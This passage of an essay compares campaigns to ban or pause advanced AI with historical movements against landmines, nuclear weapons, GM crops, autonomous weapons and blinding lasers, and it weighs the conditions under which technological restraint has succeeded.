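That October, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, began a separate process for countries that wanted a ban, as The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty* describes. Only governments that supported the goal got full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority could settle a disagreement, so opponents couldn't block the treaty. Austria wrote a draft, and 89 countries finished negotiating it in Oslo in September 1997, according to a speech published by Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights. In December, 122 countries signed.

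China, India and Russia took no part in the landmine treaty, and the United States tried to weaken the text and then didn't sign. Even so, Rosert and Sauer report that the treaty almost completely halted the use, production and trade of these mines, and that even countries outside it felt pressure to comply. A partial ban on mines is still valuable because every country that clears its fields protects its own people. But a ban on superintelligence that left out the United States and China would protect hardly anyone, since a system built in either country could endanger the rest of the world.

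Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, advises campaigners on how to change their messages, partners and targets in such conditions without giving up their principles.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons followed the landmine campaign's example. It drew renewed attention to the evidence of what nuclear weapons do to people, worked with governments that had no nuclear weapons, and in 2017 won a treaty banning them. No nuclear-armed country has joined, and the treaty hasn't removed any warheads, though it may add to the stigma against them.

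### GM crops in Europe

Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other environmental groups led the European campaign against GM crops, mostly with money from their own members. Consumer organisations, farmers and religious groups joined them. They asked governments to stop approving new GM crops and to require labels on food that contained GM ingredients, and asked supermarkets not to sell such food.

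Activists had tried to interest politicians in GM food since the 1980s with little success. Two unrelated events then changed the public mood. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of insisting that beef was safe. In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Newspapers became more hostile to GM food. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to it rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

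Most protests against GM crops were small. Some campaigners occupied Monsanto's offices in superhero costumes, and others took off their clothes at the World Food Summit. Their power came from the way people buy food. Supermarkets compete for the same shoppers, GM ingredients offered those shoppers almost nothing, and non-GM soya and maize were easy to find. A chain that dropped GM ingredients could advertise the fact, and its rivals then had to explain why they hadn't. Britain's large supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products between March 1998 and the spring of 1999.

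The European Union then approved no new GM crops from October 1998 until May 2004, although it never passed a law to stop approvals. Several countries banned crops that the EU had already allowed, and Green parties had by then entered some national governments. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would hold up further approvals until stricter rules were in place, and together they had enough votes to do it. The EU then adopted tough rules on labelling and tracing GM food. By 2018 European farmers were growing less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

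The biotechnology industry spent heavily to counter the campaigns against GM crops. Monsanto spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998, and biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC network, raised about as much as that lobbying total in a little over a year, without adjusting for inflation. AI campaigners can't assume that their opponents are weaker than those the GM campaigners faced.

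The campaign against GM crops succeeded because people distrusted the companies and the regulators, and had no reason of their own to want the product. Its success is not proof that the campaigners were right, since scientific academies have found no greater risk to health from approved GM foods than from conventional ones. The campaign had least success where avoiding GM crops was expensive, and Europe's farmers still feed their animals large quantities of imported GM soya.

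### Stop Killer Robots

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, began in 2009, when scholars who studied robots and military technology formed a committee to oppose them. The issue made little political progress until Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012 and published a full report. That was a bigger commitment of thought and resources than a press release or a meeting, according to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations. Stop Killer Robots started in London in April 2013, when a friendly-looking robot handed out stickers in Parliament Square. By 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, some of them run by veterans of the landmine campaign.

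Support from AI researchers gave the campaign against autonomous weapons unusual authority. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016) recounts that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 open letter warning of a military AI arms race. The Future of Life Institute published that letter and, eight years later, one asking for a pause in AI training. It also released *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which swarms of small drones kill students and politicians, which supplied images for the campaign because it had no photographs of victims.

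Campaigners against autonomous weapons have reached governments mainly through diplomats in Geneva and New York, using expert panels, reports and briefings. In 2020, 30 countries supported a ban. Midway through the November 2026 review conference on conventional weapons, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that wanted a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Support had clearly grown, although the two figures measure different things, since a binding agreement could regulate the weapons without banning them.

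It made little difference to the outcome. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. A majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, its supporters offered first a "framework protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, they proposed only to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to that wording too, and by half past three the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and mentioned no prohibitions. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) also attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. Experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news report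 *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Løvold concludes that countries serious about rules must now pursue them elsewhere. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* had pointed out years earlier that the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns each left these talks after a single failure, while the campaign against killer robots had stayed for ten years. The pandemic partly caused the delay.

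In 2020, Rosert and Sauer instead advised campaigners to stay in the UN talks and press for majority voting rather than consensus. They also advised asking for a duty to keep weapons under human control, because "autonomous weapons" isn't a clear category. Almost any weapon can run autonomously for part of a mission, and an observer can't tell by looking whether it is doing so. The 2026 conference supports their complaint about consensus, but it also shows how hard that rule would be to change when Russia can refuse the word "negotiate". Their advice on wording has held up better, and it also applies to superintelligence, which is no easier to recognise from outside.

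### What researchers make of the comparisons

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that it is possible to hold back a valuable technology for a long time. Countries began or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union also dropped plans for radiological "death dust". Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint. He thinks people underestimate how common such cases are because unbuilt weapons are less well known than those that were built.

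Some of Maas's examples are doubtful. He says that electric cars lost ground in the early 1900s because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine and wanted to tour the countryside, but the batteries of the time were also poor. More importantly, he finds that AI lacks much of what made restraint easier. Many of the abandoned projects needed years of expensive work before they were useful, whereas AI companies can sell each new model as they go. Others belonged to a single institution that could cancel them.

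AI Impacts, a research group, has studied three technologies in more depth: nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the planet, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms are powerful when regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk its whole standing in medicine. Regulators also tend towards caution, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

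Scientists have the most influence when a field is young. Climate researchers treated geoengineering as taboo until the editor of a leading journal raised it openly in 2006, and the number of papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI is well past that stage, with a vast literature and many thousands of careers invested in it. The group's own main doubt concerns money. AI companies can charge for what they make, but no company could collect most of the trillions of dollars a year that geoengineering might be worth to the world, so it isn't clear that anyone was strongly tempted to pursue it.

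Supporters of a halt accept some of these limits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours building the means to shut dangerous AI down worldwide, but says there are no perfect analogies, because the technologies that countries gave up usually offered modest short-term benefits. It cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a somewhat encouraging precedent. DuPont, a leading producer of those chemicals, came to support the treaty partly because it expected to make money from the replacements, a helpful condition that AI lacks.

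*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Critics of the analogy say that AI is a general-purpose technology, is developed by private companies and is hard to detect. Hatz replies that such differences can make the analogy useful, for example by showing that a policy that worked for uranium wouldn't work for software. Old proposals, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, also make new ones easier to discuss. Under that plan, the United States offered to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Researchers in the review conclude that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

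PauseAI's proposed treaty would create an agency to approve large training runs. The Chinese government could view it with the same suspicion if an American company is ahead when the treaty takes effect. Hatz persuasively defends the nuclear analogy as a source of ideas and warnings, but that defence gives little reason to think that a ban on superintelligence would succeed.

Campaigners also disagree about which movement to copy. Some want to follow climate activists and build broad public appeal, while others fear the risks of a mass movement, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. The earlier campaigns don't settle this, since the freeze drew a million marchers but produced no law, while the GM campaign held small protests and saw a halt of more than five years.

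### Where the analogies hold

AI campaigners may not have to wait for a catastrophe, even though landmine campaigners relied heavily on visible victims. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had brought them into regular use and without pressure from a mass movement. Rosert and Sauer describe how the International Committee of the Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and persuaded governments one by one, until the United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for it.

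The ban on blinding laser weapons is the closest precedent for ControlAI's briefings, and it shows that politicians will sometimes act on a danger nobody has yet suffered. But losing control of an AI system is much harder to imagine than going blind. The ban was also very narrow. Armies gave up almost nothing, because they kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. ControlAI tries for a similar bargain by accepting narrower AI, but it asks for a much larger sacrifice because companies are racing to build the systems it wants to ban.

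Cheap substitutes matter for the same reason. Shoppers who refused GM soya could eat ordinary soya, but a business that refuses the most capable AI has to do without whatever only that system can do. If specialised systems could find new drugs or write software nearly as well as general ones, a ban would mean giving up much less, and campaigners would have good reason to publicise any evidence that specialised systems can do this.

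In one respect AI looks easier to restrain than landmines, which dozens of countries could make. Only a few companies can afford to train the most powerful models, and they depend on advanced chips that few firms can produce. The GM campaign also benefited from concentration, but mainly among supermarkets, which wanted to keep their customers happy. The customers of AI companies mostly want better models, so few are likely to join a boycott. Chips are a more promising target, which is why PauseAI US concentrates on hardware.

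The military value of AI makes the AI campaigns' task much harder. Studies could show that landmines rarely decide wars, but nobody could say the same of advanced AI with much confidence. The nuclear freeze campaign had the best answer to this problem, because it asked both superpowers to stop together. Each would want to check that the other had stopped. Satellites could count missile silos in the 1980s, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

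Gaps in enforcement would also do more harm with AI. If a country hides a few thousand mines, the landmine treaty can still be largely effective. AI Impacts warns that one powerful AI system might be enough to endanger the whole world, so rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power might still fail. However, AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop an existing technology from spreading, which favours campaigning before superintelligence exists.

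The AI campaigns' greatest strength is their support from people inside the field. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent modern AI, have both called for limits on it. The freeze movement had former officials such as Roger Molander, who had worked on nuclear strategy at the White House before organising a week of events about nuclear war. The landmine campaign had veterans and mine clearers, but few GM scientists joined the protests against their own work. Support from insiders makes a warning harder to dismiss as ignorance, but it also lets opponents say that the industry is advertising itself. Surgeons who treat landmine victims don't face that accusation. Expert support may also fail to sway governments, as it did in the case of Stop Killer Robots, where 3,000 researchers' signatures didn't persuade Russia or the United States.

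### The campaigns nobody remembers

Famous campaigns are a misleading sample because people mostly remember the ones that achieved something. Carpenter (2011) found in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* that selection also happens earlier, when campaigners choose their issues. For the weapons that campaigners got banned after 1990, there were at least as many comparable ones that they never seriously took up, such as depleted uranium ammunition. A few well-connected organisations largely decided which weapons became causes. Carpenter's other example of a neglected weapon was autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch adopted that issue the following year and a campaign followed, which supports the finding about well-connected organisations. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter uses that campaign to ask why some issues attract the world's attention and others don't.

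AI risk has already attracted rich donors and several organisations of its own. Comparing it with landmines still makes its prospects look better than they are, because the landmine campaign is famous for winning. The comparison of ControlAI with eight other British campaigns has a milder form of the same problem, since all eight had grown large enough to leave good records.

Maas's forgotten cases of restraint suggest the opposite, but they can't give a success rate either, because his list leaves out the technologies that went ahead despite objections. With 160 cases on the list, restraint succeeded half the time if another 160 technologies went ahead, but only 1% of the time if 15,840 did. Many of his cases also ended because of cost or bureaucratic quarrels, with no campaign involved. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists GM crops and landmines only as plausible cases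 that the group hasn't investigated.

A better study would start with every technology that a campaign group or scientific body called dangerous in, say, 1990, and follow them all for 30 years. Until somebody does that, the conditions below are a more useful guide than the number of past victories. The last column covers campaigns to ban or pause advanced AI.

| | Nuclear freeze | Landmines | GM crops in Europe | Autonomous weapons | Advanced AI |
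|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Many, in dozens of countries | None from eating GM food | Hard to attribute | Some from present harms, none from superintelligence |
| Cheap substitutes | Existing arsenals | Other defensive weapons | Ordinary crops | Remotely operated weapons | Narrower AI, for some uses |
| Producers | Mainly two governments | Dozens of countries | A few seed companies | Many arms makers | A few companies, using chips from a few suppliers |
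| Military value | Very high | Limited | None | High | Very high |
| Checking compliance | Possible for tests and large missiles | Imperfect, but small breaches do limited harm | Easy, with laboratory tests | Very hard | Hard, and one breach could be disastrous |
| Supporters from inside | Former officials and scientists | Veterans and mine clearers | Few | Thousands of AI researchers | Leading AI researchers and some company staff |
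| Result | Non-binding House vote and some influence on later talks | Treaty without the largest military powers | Halt from 1998 to 2004, then strict rules | No treaty by late 2026 | State disclosure laws, but no ban or pause |
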